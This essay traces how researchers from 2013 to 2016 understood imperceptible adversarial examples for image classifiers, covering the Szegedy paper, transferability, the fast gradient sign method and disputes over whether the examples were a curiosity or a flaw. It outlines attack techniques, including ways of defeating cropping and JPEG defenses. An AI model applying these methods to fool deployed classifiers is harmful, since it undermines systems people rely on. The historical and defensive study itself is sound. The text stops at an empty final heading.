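# How the first imperceptible adversarial examples were understood: as a curiosity, a flaw or a security threat

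## The 2013 discovery and the terms used to describe it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph. A model might correctly label a picture of a dog, for example, but label it an ostrich after someone changes the pixel values by amounts too small to notice. The difference between the altered picture and the original is called the adversarial perturbation.

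In December 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that imperceptible changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. The team, from Google, New York University, the University of Montreal and Facebook, found such changes for every image and every network they tried. In 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations made the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on attacking neural networks and defending them (ICLR, 2024). The paper itself was not about attack or defense. For about three years after publication, readers disagreed about whether the result was a by-product of the search that found it, a flaw in deep learning, proof that networks do not see as people do, or a weakness that an attacker could use.

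### Image classifiers and the expectation of smoothness

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. Here the list is called x, its length is m, and its numbers are scaled to run from 0 to 1. An image classifier is a function f that takes x and returns one of k labels, such as "dog" or "the digit 7". A neural network computes f through layers of simple arithmetic, using constants called weights. To train the network, researchers run labeled images through it, measure its error with a loss function, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

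Researchers then judge the network on a test set, which contains images they kept out of training. These images normally come from the same source as the training images, so a good test score means that the network handles new images of the kind it learned from. Goodfellow (2018) recalled in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that by about 2013 the best systems had reached roughly human scores on several such benchmarks. He thought adversarial examples would have interested few people before then, because mistakes were normal.

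A network with a good test score seemed certain to tolerate tiny changes to an image. A good network correctly labels two photographs of the same dog from different angles, even though they differ in nearly every pixel, often by a lot, so a copy of one photograph with each pixel changed by one percent should have been much easier. Szegedy and colleagues stated the assumption that around any training image x there is some small radius ε such that, for every change r smaller than ε, the network still gives the correct class a high probability. They pointed out that people who argued for deep networks because these networks generalize to distant images, such as the same object from a new viewpoint, had assumed that the networks would also handle nearby images.

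This reasoning had a gap that is easier to see in hindsight. A test score is an average over pictures that people happened to collect, so it gives no direct information about pictures that nobody would collect, including those a computer can make by slightly altering each collected picture.

### The search for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues posed the construction as an optimization problem. Take an image x and pick a wrong label l. Then find the change r that solves:

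minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at every pixel. The condition f(x + r) = l requires the network to give the chosen wrong label. Restricting x + r to [0, 1]^m keeps every pixel between black and white, so the result is still a valid image. The image x + r is therefore the closest one to x that the network labels l.

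Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so the team solved an easier problem in its place:

minimize c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The term c|r| penalizes large changes, and the loss term falls as the network comes closer to answering l. To minimize the sum, the team used L-BFGS, a standard numerical method that follows the slope of a function downhill. Here the slope is the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. Unlike training, which adjusts the weights, this procedure keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The team repeated it for different values of c until the wrong label appeared. They describe this as looking for the smallest c that works, but since c multiplies the size of the change, the largest c that works should give the smallest r. The method would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, meaning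 bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss is not convex, so smaller changes than the ones they reported may have existed.

Computing those slopes requires full knowledge of the network's structure and weights. Researchers later called attacks that use this knowledge white-box attacks.

### Results on photographs and digits

The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, and the network was AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet competition in 2012. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports an average distortion of 0.006508 over 64 examples. For its digit experiments, the paper defines distortion as the square root of the mean squared change per pixel. If the same formula applies to the photographs, the typical pixel changed by less than two steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The differences had to be magnified tenfold to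 be visible in print. AlexNet labeled every altered picture in the printed examples an ostrich, and the paper stresses that these examples were chosen at random. A classifier built on a second network, which had about a billion weights and was trained on images from YouTube, also stopped recognizing pictures of cars as cars once they were altered.

Most of the numbers come from MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, 784 pixels each. The team compared its perturbations of these images with random noise, which matters because any classifier fails if enough noise covers the picture. Networks scored 0% on adversarial digits made for them with a distortion of about 0.06. On digits under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, accuracy was still 51%, although a person can hardly read the digits. The failures therefore depend on the direction of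 the change as well as its size, and a random change almost never has the right direction.

Some secondary accounts give the noise level as 0.1, including Shalizi (2014), *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, which gives that figure next to the 51% accuracy. This must be a slip, because 51% accuracy means errors on 49% of digits, and in the original paper's comparison, noise of 0.1 caused errors on between 0% and 18.3%, depending on the classifier.

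### Examples that carry over to other networks

The researchers had expected the exact form of each perturbation to be an accident of one training run. To check, they tested digits altered to fool one classifier on other classifiers. Some of the results follow, as the percentage of digits that each classifier got wrong. The numbers in a network's name give the sizes of its layers. The autoencoder is a network that first learned to reproduce its input and then had a classifier added on top. "Linear" means a classifier without hidden layers, and weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training.

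| Digits altered to fool | Linear, weak decay | 100-100-10 | 200-200-10 | Autoencoder | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% | 0.058 |
| 200-200-10 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.086 |
| Linear, very strong decay | 71.9% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% | 0.14 |
| *Gaussian noise, 0.1* | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.1 |
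| *Gaussian noise, 0.3* | 15.6% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% | 0.3 |

The noise rows provide a baseline for the other rows. Digits altered to fool the 200-200-10 network caused errors on 20.3% of cases in the 100-100-10 network, while noise 50% larger caused none. The perturbations therefore carry over from one network to the other, and they cause far more errors than random noise of a similar size.

The examples carry over very unevenly, however. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" says that "a relatively large fraction" of them fool other networks, which describes the 20.3% figure better than the 2% on the autoencoder. The highest figures come from examples made for the linear classifier with very strong decay, and those perturbations were more than twice as large as the ones for the two small networks. That classifier also got about 21% of its unaltered training digits wrong, so its 21.1%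 error on digits altered to fool the 100-100-10 network is no evidence that those examples carried over. The table covers only small models on small gray digits. The team did not yet have such results on MNIST for convolutional networks, the kind people use for photographs.

To test the role of the training data, the team split the MNIST training set into two non-overlapping halves of 30,000 images each. They trained two networks on one half and one on the other, and all three had similar test errors of about 2%. Again, a relatively large fraction of the examples made for one network also fooled a network trained on the other half. The team called this the most surprising part. If adversarial examples came only from quirks a network learned from its particular training images, a network trained on different images should have had different weak points.

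This tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to be misclassified by another is now called transferability. It allows a black-box attack, in which the attacker can at most submit inputs to the model and see its outputs. Such an attacker can build their own model, make adversarial examples for it, and send those to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses the now usual term "surrogate" for the attacker's own model, and its attacker sends the target no trial inputs beforehand. The term "black-box" has always been used inconsistently, and Goodfellow complained in 2018 that papers on such attacks allowed attackers quite different amounts of access. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues took their table to mean that the examples are "somewhat universal" and do not come from overfitting to one model, but they did not conclude that it made black-box attacks possible.

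### Blind spots, with no attacker

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes the properties it reports as "counter-intuitive" in its abstract, and discusses adversarial examples in a section headed "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". The paper also reports a separate finding about the inner workings of networks. Researchers used to interpret a single unit by collecting the images that excite it most, such as pictures of white flowers. Szegedy and colleagues showed that a random mixture of units yields collections that look just as meaningful, and concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of a layer's activity rather than in single units.

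Szegedy later gave a mundane reason for the pairing. In Scale AI's undated interview *Christian Szegedy*, he said that he had found the examples in 2011 and set them aside for almost two years. Wojciech Zaremba then proposed a joint paper on various odd properties of networks, but several would-be contributors dropped out, so adversarial examples made up most of it. Szegedy and his manager had earlier planned their own paper, to be called something like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks". The 2011 date comes from Szegedy's memory and is hard to check, but Goodfellow, one of the seven authors, has an e-mail from 2012 that mentions the work.

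"Intriguing properties of neural networks" proposed using adversarial examples to improve training. It compared the method to hard-negative mining, a computer vision practice in which engineers look for training cases that the model gets wrong and then train on more of them. Random distortions of the training images were already common, but the paper considered them inefficient because adversarial images sit in small "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. In an early test, a 100-100-10 network was trained on MNIST with a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples mixed in. Its test error fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when the training also used adversarial versions of the signals inside the network, generated layer by layer. This is thin evidence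 for a new training method, since it comes from one small network and one easy data set, and the margin over dropout was perhaps a tenth of a percentage point.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" doesn't mention an attacker, a motive for fooling a classifier, or security. The only hint of these is the word "adversarial", which Goodfellow says he coined while helping to write the paper.

Other researchers were already studying how to attack classifiers. Goodfellow (2016) opens his lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* with a timeline that starts with a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues on fooling spam filters, followed by a 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues on evading classifiers, including neural networks. Biggio's group published some months before Szegedy's. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) nonetheless credits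 Szegedy and colleagues with the first observation. The credit seems fair for changes to large photographs that people cannot see.

### How small is imperceptible?

Szegedy and colleagues wrote of "a certain imperceptible perturbation" in the abstract that is still on the paper's listing page. By the fourth version, dated 19 February 2014, they had changed this in the paper itself to "hardly perceptible", though "imperceptible" remained in the introduction. They also softened "visually indistinguishable" to "visually hard to distinguish". But the stronger wording was what spread, and three months after the last revision, mikejuk's Slashdot post *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net* still quoted "visually indistinguishable" to the technology forum's general audience.

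Imperceptible means that a person comparing the two images does not notice the change. Szegedy and colleagues did not test this on viewers. They looked at the pictures, printed some, and reported the size of the changes. Most papers of the period likewise judged by eye or set a numerical limit on the perturbation, usually on its norm, a measure of total size such as the Euclidean length above. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) questioned whether these norms match what people perceive as similar. *Catastrophic Child's Play* (2019) complained that nobody had tried to define "indistinguishable", and that most researchers used changes so small that the question did not come up.

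### Fooling images and other later terms

A fooling image is an image that means nothing to people but that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. It might look like television static, yet the network labels it a lion. Nguyen and colleagues produced such images at the end of 2014. They are easy to confuse with adversarial examples because both cause a good network to make obvious mistakes, but an adversarial example starts from a real picture and stays close to it, while a fooling image need not resemble any real picture. In his notes, Shalizi explains that Szegedy's team looked for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, while Nguyen's team looked for the largest change that leaves the answer the same. Many writers still confused the two. *When DNNs go wrong* (2017), a blog post summarizing the work on fooling images, calls them "adversarial examples" throughout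 its explanation.

The meaning of "adversarial example" has widened. By 2018 Goodfellow preferred to count any input designed to cause a mistake, even if the change was large or there was no original to change. His example was a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which he had deliberately sought out. The older, narrower sense fits the arguments of 2013 to 2016, because people then were startled by how small the change was.

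Researchers needed two more terms once they began to treat adversarial examples as a security problem. A physical-world attack is one that still works when a camera or other sensor views the altered object, or a print of the altered picture. A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can change. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes it more briefly as the rules of the attack. The 2013 paper has no threat model, which is one reason readers could interpret it so differently.

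### Papers and demonstrations, 2013 to 2016

- **2013.** Biggio and colleagues publish their evasion attacks on classifiers, with an attacker in view from the start.
- **December 2013.** Szegedy and colleagues post *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and revise it three times by February 2014.
- **May 2014.** The Slashdot post asks what happens if a self-driving car takes a pedestrian for clear road, and readers argue over whether the result matters.
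- **December 2014.** Nguyen and colleagues publish their fooling images.
- **December 2014.** Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, object that people have read the effect as a flaw of deep networks in particular, although linear classifiers have it too. They also give a much cheaper way to make the examples.
- **2016.** Papernot and colleagues show transfer between quite different kinds of models, and fool classifiers that they can reach only over the internet.
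- **2016.** Kurakin and colleagues test whether adversarial examples still work through a camera.
- **2016.** Liu and colleagues improve transfer by making examples that fool several models at once.
- **October 2016.** Goodfellow, lecturing at Berkeley, lists "practical attacks" on hosted classifiers, malware detectors and cameras, and sketches hypothetical ones on autonomous vehicles.

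## The argument that adversarial examples are a curiosity

The easiest response to the 2013 result was to treat it as a curiosity. The argument was roughly that people find adversarial examples only by searching for them, that they almost never occur among natural images, and that inputs that do not occur in practice do not matter. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, wrote that early skeptics pictured the examples as isolated points that only a guided search with complete access to the model could reach. As late as October 2016, Graese, Rozsa and Boult, in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, called them "an academic curiosity, not a security threat", but they limited this claim to systems that read text.

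### Four meanings of "artifact"

Szegedy and colleagues had anticipated part of this, and wrote in their abstract that the perturbations are "not a random artifact of learning". But "artifact" could mean several things. The examples could be a product of the optimizer that searches for them, of one training run, of one training set, or of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If they came from a single training run, engineers could solve the problem by retraining the network or averaging several networks. If they came from geometry, every image classifier would have them, which would be a reason for concern.

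The easiest explanation to rule out is that adversarial examples were an artifact of the optimizer used to find them. In December 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* replaced the long L-BFGS search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method. The method calculates once how the loss changes with each pixel, then shifts every pixel by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST digits, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits and a linear classifier misclassified 99.9%. A change of that size is easy to see on a digit, but the method also worked on a photograph with changes of about one brightness step. Such a crude method would probably fail if the examples depended on some peculiarity of L-BFGS.

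Quirks of a single training run cannot explain adversarial examples either, since the examples carry over between networks. Goodfellow and his co-authors also tested whether averaging would prevent the errors, using twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds. The averaged group misclassified 91.1% of the digits when the attack targeted the whole group, and still 87.9% when it targeted only one member.

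The evidence that adversarial examples carry over between networks trained on different data is weaker than the wording of the 2013 paper suggests. Digits altered to fool a network trained on one half of MNIST fooled networks trained on the other half only 5% to 8% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for random noise of similar size. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while the rate for noise stayed below 3%. Networks trained on different images therefore share some weaknesses, but the smallest perturbation that fools one network usually doesn't fool another.

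### High dimensions and gaps in the data

The geometric sense came up on 13 November 2014, when a machine learning reading group at Carnegie Mellon University discussed the 2013 paper. Shalizi, who presented it, recorded a suggestion from David Choi that the effect might be generic in very high dimensions, because most of the volume of a closed body lies near its surface. For a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions, the share of the volume within a distance ε of the surface is

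1 − (1 − ε)^m

With ε = 0.01, this fraction is about 3% in three dimensions and 99.96% in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit. If the set of images a network labels "dog" resembles such a body, most points in it are very close to images the network labels as something else. Choi added the condition that the margin around the boundary is not very large.

Real photographs of dogs are not spread evenly through that set, so the volume argument doesn't show where they lie. But high dimensions do explain how a boundary can be close to an image while random noise rarely crosses it. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat. A change aimed straight at the boundary moves the image toward it by the change's full length, while a random change of the same length typically moves the image toward or away from it by only about 1/√m of that length. To reach the boundary, random noise therefore has to be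 around 28 times as long as a change aimed straight at it for a digit, and nearly 400 times as long for a color photograph of 221 by 221 pixels.

Conversely, if modest random noise causes even occasional errors, a boundary must be quite close, and a well-aimed change can reach it. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) states this later view in its title. On this view, adversarial examples are unsurprising, but they are still errors, and their cause is shared by image classifiers in general.

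Shalizi gave his own explanation under the heading "be careful what you wish for". Training rewards a network for correct answers on a finite set of images, with big gaps around each one. It doesn't reward smooth behavior inside those gaps, so the network is doing what it was designed to do. His notes support this by saying that ten million images is far fewer than the dimension of the input space. This is a mistake if dimension means the number of pixel values, which is roughly 150,000 for such a photograph, but the gaps are still enormous. He wondered whether networks simply needed many more images, and how many a baby sees in its first year.

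If a network meets its specification and still calls a dog an ostrich after an imperceptible change to the image, the specification leaves out something people want. This seems closer to a reason to worry than a reason not to, though people sometimes take it as the latter. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* makes the same point about standard training, which doesn't require networks to resist such changes.

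### How rare the examples are

Szegedy and colleagues had to explain how a network could do well on a test set yet misclassify slightly altered versions of nearly every image in it. They suggested that adversarial examples have extremely low probability, so a test set rarely or never contains one, but are also dense, like the rational numbers, so one lies near virtually every test image. They said they did not know how often adversarial examples appear.

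At the reading group, Martin Azizyan pointed out that a classifier can be wrong on a dense set of inputs without raising its risk, which is its average error over the data. The rational numbers are an example of a dense set. There is one between any two real numbers, yet a number picked at random from an interval has zero probability of being rational. Shalizi accepted this but doubted that anyone could prove such a set of "adversarial dogs" exists.

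The comparison is not literally true of neural networks. The score that a network gives each class changes continuously with the pixels. If an altered photograph of a dog scores higher as an ostrich than as a dog, so does every image close enough to it, so an adversarial example is always surrounded by others. For the same reason, if the network classifies the original photograph correctly by any margin, it also classifies every image within some small radius correctly. A looser claim could still be true, that this radius is small and that the wrong answers just outside it take up a small share of the nearby images, but researchers have to measure how small each one is.

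In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a 2015 article on common misconceptions, Goodfellow rejected the idea that adversarial examples occupy small pockets. He wrote that networks misclassify most arbitrary points in pixel space, and one network he tested labeled roughly 70% of random noise images as horses with high confidence. This shows that a network can be confidently wrong over most of pixel space. But noise images have no correct label and are far from any photograph, so we can't infer much from the result about how common errors are near real pictures.

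Networks also differ in which animal they wrongly name. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, gave a confident label to 93.4% of noise images. It labeled about half of these mistakes frogs and none of them horses. Goodfellow and his co-authors could train a network to stop making this mistake on plain noise, but it could still be fooled by noise altered with a single gradient step. Rare errors close to an input can therefore persist after the common ones have gone.

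### Whether natural images ever qualify

Goodfellow agreed in the 2015 article that adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur naturally. A year later he co-authored a paper that qualified this, *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016). It looked at changes that happen to pictures all the time, such as compression, resizing and cropping. In one example, a classifier gave "fox" a score of 27% on one video frame and 63% on the next, although the two frames look the same.

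Their averages are less dramatic. Inception, a leading photograph classifier of the time, got 77.8% of ImageNet pictures right, and 75.1% after JPEG compression at quality 50. Accuracy fell to 61.1% at quality 10, but compression that heavy is usually visible. Small natural changes therefore flip only a minority of answers, while an adversarial search changes the answer for nearly every picture.

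Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, asked whether an imperceptible change could correct a network's answer on a photograph it already got wrong. They called photographs that could be corrected this way natural adversarial images. Using more than 200,000 pictures of faces, they trained 40 networks, each to classify one attribute such as "young" or "wavy hair". Nearly 73% of the training images that the networks got wrong could be corrected this way. They used a similarity score in place of human viewers to determine whether a change was imperceptible. More than half of the natural adversarial images they found early in training were still adversarial when training ended. *Facial Attributes* (2018) repeats the finding that such images occur naturally.

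The name overstates the result. A wrong answer that a tiny change can fix is a near miss, and any classifier will have near misses around its boundaries. By the paper's counts, the same method could flip only a little over a third of the correct answers. The study is good evidence that boundaries run close to many ordinary photographs, but it is not evidence that the carefully aimed perturbations of 2013 turn up by chance. The premise that they almost never do seems correct.

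### Tests of how easily the effect disappears

If adversarial images were isolated points, any small disturbance should restore the right answer. Gu and Rigazio (2014) started from that expectation in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* and tried to push altered digits out of the network's blind spots with noise and blur. Both helped, but the network still misclassified many of the digits, and Gu and Rigazio concluded that the blind spots are relatively large.

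Tabacof and Valle measured this more directly. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, two for digits and one for photographs. They then made 100 noisy copies of each image at each of several noise levels and counted how many kept the adversarial label. To remove the wrong label completely, they had to add noise considerably stronger than the perturbation that had produced it, especially for photographs. The original images were much more stable than the adversarial ones. For the typical photograph, either nearly all the copies at a given noise level kept their label or nearly all lost it.

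That result has held up, and continuity alone rules out isolated points. But the comparison with the originals needs some care, because the search is for the smallest perturbation that works. It therefore stops just past the boundary, where an image is bound to be less stable than one well inside its class.

Other researchers tried ordinary image processing. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, cropped the picture around the object, much as an eye fixes on one part of a scene. They argued that networks learn to recognize an object after it moves or changes size, but that a perturbation loses its effect when it moves. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, resaved altered photographs as JPG files. They suggested that natural images occupy a thin part of pixel space,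 that adversarial perturbations push images out of it, and that compression might bring them back. Graese and colleagues imitated a scanner by shifting, blurring and cropping digits, and tried binarization, which turns every pixel black or white.

| Test | Classifier | Accuracy on originals | On adversarial images | After the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and Rigazio: strong blur | Digits | 99.1% | 0% | 56.2% |
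| Luo and colleagues: crop to the object | Photographs (AlexNet, top five guesses) | 78.4% | 0.5% | 78.0% |
| Dziugaite and colleagues: JPG, change of 1 brightness step | Photographs | 58% | 23% | 48% |
| The same, 5 steps | Photographs | 58% | 11% | 26% |
| The same, 10 steps | Photographs | 58% | 9% | 17% |
| Graese and colleagues: shift by one pixel | Digits | 99.0% | 0% | 65.3% |
| The same: average of five crops | Digits | 99.0% | 0% | 90.9% |
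| The same: binarization | Digits | 99.0% | 0% | 99.2% |

These recoveries were the best evidence that adversarial examples were a curiosity, but they depended heavily on the size of the perturbation. In the cropping and scanning tests, the researchers used perturbations barely large enough to fool the network. Dziugaite and colleagues varied the size and found that JPG compression undid most of the damage from a one-step change but little of the damage from a ten-step change, which they considered barely visible to an untrained eye. They also shuffled the changes that JPG had made and added those instead, and accuracy fell to 7%. Compression therefore does something more specific than adding noise, though they did not claim to understand what.

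Binarization worked almost perfectly on MNIST digits because their pixels, unlike those of photographs, are nearly all black or white already. Rounding each pixel to black or white therefore erases any change too small to push it past the midpoint.

A bigger problem is that the attacker in these tests did not know about the extra step. Gu and Rigazio had already trained a second network to clean altered digits before classification, and it removed at least 90% of the errors. But when they treated the cleaner and the classifier as one network and searched again, they found adversarial examples with even smaller distortions, averaging 0.049 instead of 0.084 for one of the networks. Luo and colleagues likewise found new perturbations for the cropped picture, but argued that the defender could always switch to another crop.

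That hope did not last. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, proposed cropping, JPG compression and several related steps as defenses, the strongest of which kept accuracy above 60%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reduced that accuracy to 0%. For random crops, they averaged the gradient over many crops, so that the perturbation worked for most of them. JPG compression has no useful gradient, so they compressed the image as usual but computed the gradient as if compression had left it unchanged. Their perturbations were several times larger than the 2013 average for AlexNet, so processing may still make an attack harder to hide. The earlier tests had correctly measured how fragile adversarial examples are when they aren't designed to survive processing, but several readers took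 this fragility for a property of adversarial examples in general.

Graese and colleagues also applied the fragility argument to self-driving cars. If a camera sees a sign in 30 frames, and the network independently gets each altered frame right 90% of the time, they put the chance of 15 errors at about one in a million. Their formula gives a number about ten times smaller, but the assumption of independence is a worse problem. All 30 frames show the same sign with the same marks on it, so a perturbation that fools the network in one frame is likely to fool it in the next.

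### Whether rarity makes them harmless

The remaining premise is that inputs which do not occur in practice do not matter. Goodfellow replied in 2015 that training on adversarial examples can improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, and that adversarial examples do occur when somebody, such as a spammer trying to get past a filter, wants the system to fail.

Adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images, but it would be hard to persuade a skeptic that adversarial examples were important with such a small gain alone. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, it cut a network's error on unaltered MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78% over five runs. The 0.78% was the best published result for the version of MNIST in which networks get no information about the arrangement of the pixels, but it was statistically indistinguishable from another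 method's 0.79%.

The example of the spammer is a much better reply, because how often an input appears in natural data predicts how often a system will meet it only while nobody chooses inputs to cause errors. Graese and colleagues conceded this at the end of their paper. They wrote that their results do not cover someone who sends an image file straight to the classifier to get past an image filter or to change the amount deposited in their own bank account.

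## A flaw in deep networks, or in machine learning generally?

If rarity does not excuse adversarial examples, they are a fault in something, and people soon disagreed about what. A behavior is a flaw only if it falls short of some expectation, and the networks of 2013 did what they were trained to do. Nobody had trained them to ignore imperceptible changes. Someone who thinks they should have done so anyway can blame deep networks, the way people train them, or machine learning as a whole. The answer matters in practice because an engineer can avoid the fault by going back to an older, simpler kind of model only if those models don't share it.

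### The first popular accounts

The first popular accounts blamed deep networks. In May 2014, Mike James ranked the discovery with backpropagation, the procedure that makes deep networks trainable, and said on the programming website I Programmer that people could not rely on neural networks in safety-critical systems. A Slashdot post about the discovery by mikejuk drew about 230 comments.

Many commenters were not impressed. One wrote that people who worked with neural networks had suspected something of the kind from the beginning, and that it was no surprise to see "non-linear classifiers behave non-linearly". But the same commenter called the paper the first demonstration of the effect. Suspecting that a network has some odd boundaries is much easier than predicting that one of them runs close to nearly every picture. The commenter's explanation was also doubtful, since seven months later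 Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that networks fail because they are too linear.

Another commenter gave a better reason not to be surprised. The "probably approximately correct" model is a standard theory of when success on training data carries over to new data. It allows any probability distribution, but the training and test data must follow the same one. Someone who searches for pictures that the network gets wrong is choosing the test data, so the theory's guarantee no longer applies. This is right, and it means that the networks' errors did not contradict the theory. The argument applies equally to any method that learns from examples, whether or not it uses a deep network.

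Commenters suggested looking again from a slightly different angle, letting several networks vote, or adding noise and averaging the answers. These remedies would work if the errors were small and scattered, but the tests with noise and with twelve networks showed that the errors usually aren't. The twelve networks were all of one kind, though, and a more varied group might have done better. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) combined the votes of five different kinds of model, but the group still misclassified 44.14% of the digits altered to fool one kind, logistic regression.

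The thread also discussed James's warning about safety. One reader had taken a course on robotic cars from Sebastian Thrun, a leader of Google's self-driving car project, and recalled no mention of neural networks. As far as he could tell, the car avoided obstacles with a laser scanner and fixed rules. Another reader thought that people could accept a system that is occasionally wrong, but would be much less likely to accept a driving algorithm with repeatable failures. James's warning seems fair about what engineers could guarantee in 2014, because nobody could say which inputs a network would get wrong. It was less well supported as a prediction about whole vehicles, since Szegedy and colleagues had tested only classifiers, one picture at a time.

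In June 2014 Ran Bi, a master's student in data science at New York University, published *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?* on KDnuggets, a data science website. She wrote that the researchers had found the flaw in "almost every deep neural network", although they had tested only a handful. The summary above her article suggested that the flaw might extend to all neural networks, "including possibly a human brain". If so, it would not be specific to deep networks, but Bi offered no evidence for this. She made a stronger practical point when she noted that "rare" does not mean never, and asked readers to imagine systems with such blind spots in criminal detection, security devices or banking.

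The 2013 paper also included examples that fooled linear classifiers, so there was evidence from the start that the problem went beyond deep networks. Neither Bi nor the Slashdot post mentioned this result.

### Lipton's reply

Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, replied on KDnuggets on 26 January 2015 in *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*. He complained that the press had sensationalized the findings and that blog posts, a YouTube video and others had sometimes distorted them. Bi's article contains one such distortion, misreporting the 2013 finding about random mixtures of units as a finding that networks can correctly classify randomly distorted pictures.

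Lipton thought the findings were shocking only to people who expected networks to have human-like cognition. This seems too dismissive, because Szegedy and colleagues had expected only that nearly identical pictures would get the same label. A system could do that without seeing anything like the way a person does.

His main argument was that nearly all machine learning models have the same weakness. One example was logistic regression, a linear model that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If the model uses thousands of features, someone can flip its answer by setting just one very high or very low, and a person who checks only a few features may not notice. His other example was a decision tree, which sorts an input by a series of questions about its features. Changing one yes-or-no feature can send the input down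 the wrong branch.

Both examples are correct, but they don't quite match the 2013 result. Setting one input to an extreme value is a large change that is hard to spot in a long list, while Szegedy and colleagues changed many pixels by tiny amounts in a picture people could see in full. Lipton acknowledged that pixel values, unlike the input in his example, have fixed limits, and he reported no experiments. His article therefore shows that other models are easy to manipulate, but leaves open whether they fail on changes as small as those that fooled AlexNet. He also doubted that attackers would often have the access to the model they need.

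Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, and his former student Goodfellow joined a discussion of the article in its comments. Gregory Piatetsky, the editor of KDnuggets, thought the discussion was too good to leave "buried in the comments" and asked Goodfellow to expand on his part. Goodfellow did so in the 2015 article on common misconceptions.

Tabacof and Valle later wrote that adversarial images had "divided the Machine Learning community", with some people calling them a deep flaw of deep networks. They cited only Bi's article for that view, so the disagreement may have been less among researchers than between researchers and popular commentators.

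### Fooling a linear classifier

In November 2014 Shalizi told his reading group that, to be fair to neural networks, someone should try the same experiment on other classifiers, such as a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin. His *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* add that any method using a high-dimensional feature space might be vulnerable.

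In March 2015 Andrej Karpathy, a doctoral student at Stanford, published a test of this kind in his blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*. He shrank 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a linear classifier to sort them into 1,000 classes. To make it label a picture a goldfish, he added a small fraction of the classifier's goldfish weights to the picture. He didn't have to search for the right change, because the weights in a linear model show how each pixel value affects the score. The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals, and Karpathy concluded that the results were "not a 'flaw' in Deep Learning". He thought deep networks inherit the weakness from the linear operations they are built from.

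Karpathy's best linear classifier got only 3.0% of ordinary photographs right. That is thirty times better than guessing, but such an inaccurate model is weak evidence about whether good models share a fault. Karpathy also admitted that his examples were less impressive than those made for deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had a more convincing case, a logistic regression model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range raised the error rate to 99%, though people can still read the altered digits easily.

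Karpathy also varied the penalty on large weights. With a strong penalty, the classifier was harder to fool, and the altered pictures looked noticeably different from the originals, but its accuracy fell to 1.6%. With a very weak penalty, its accuracy was 2.8%, but it gave wrong labels with 100% confidence to pictures that looked virtually unchanged. Even this simple model was less accurate when it was harder to fool, and he did not know whether the same would hold for deep networks.

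### A worked example

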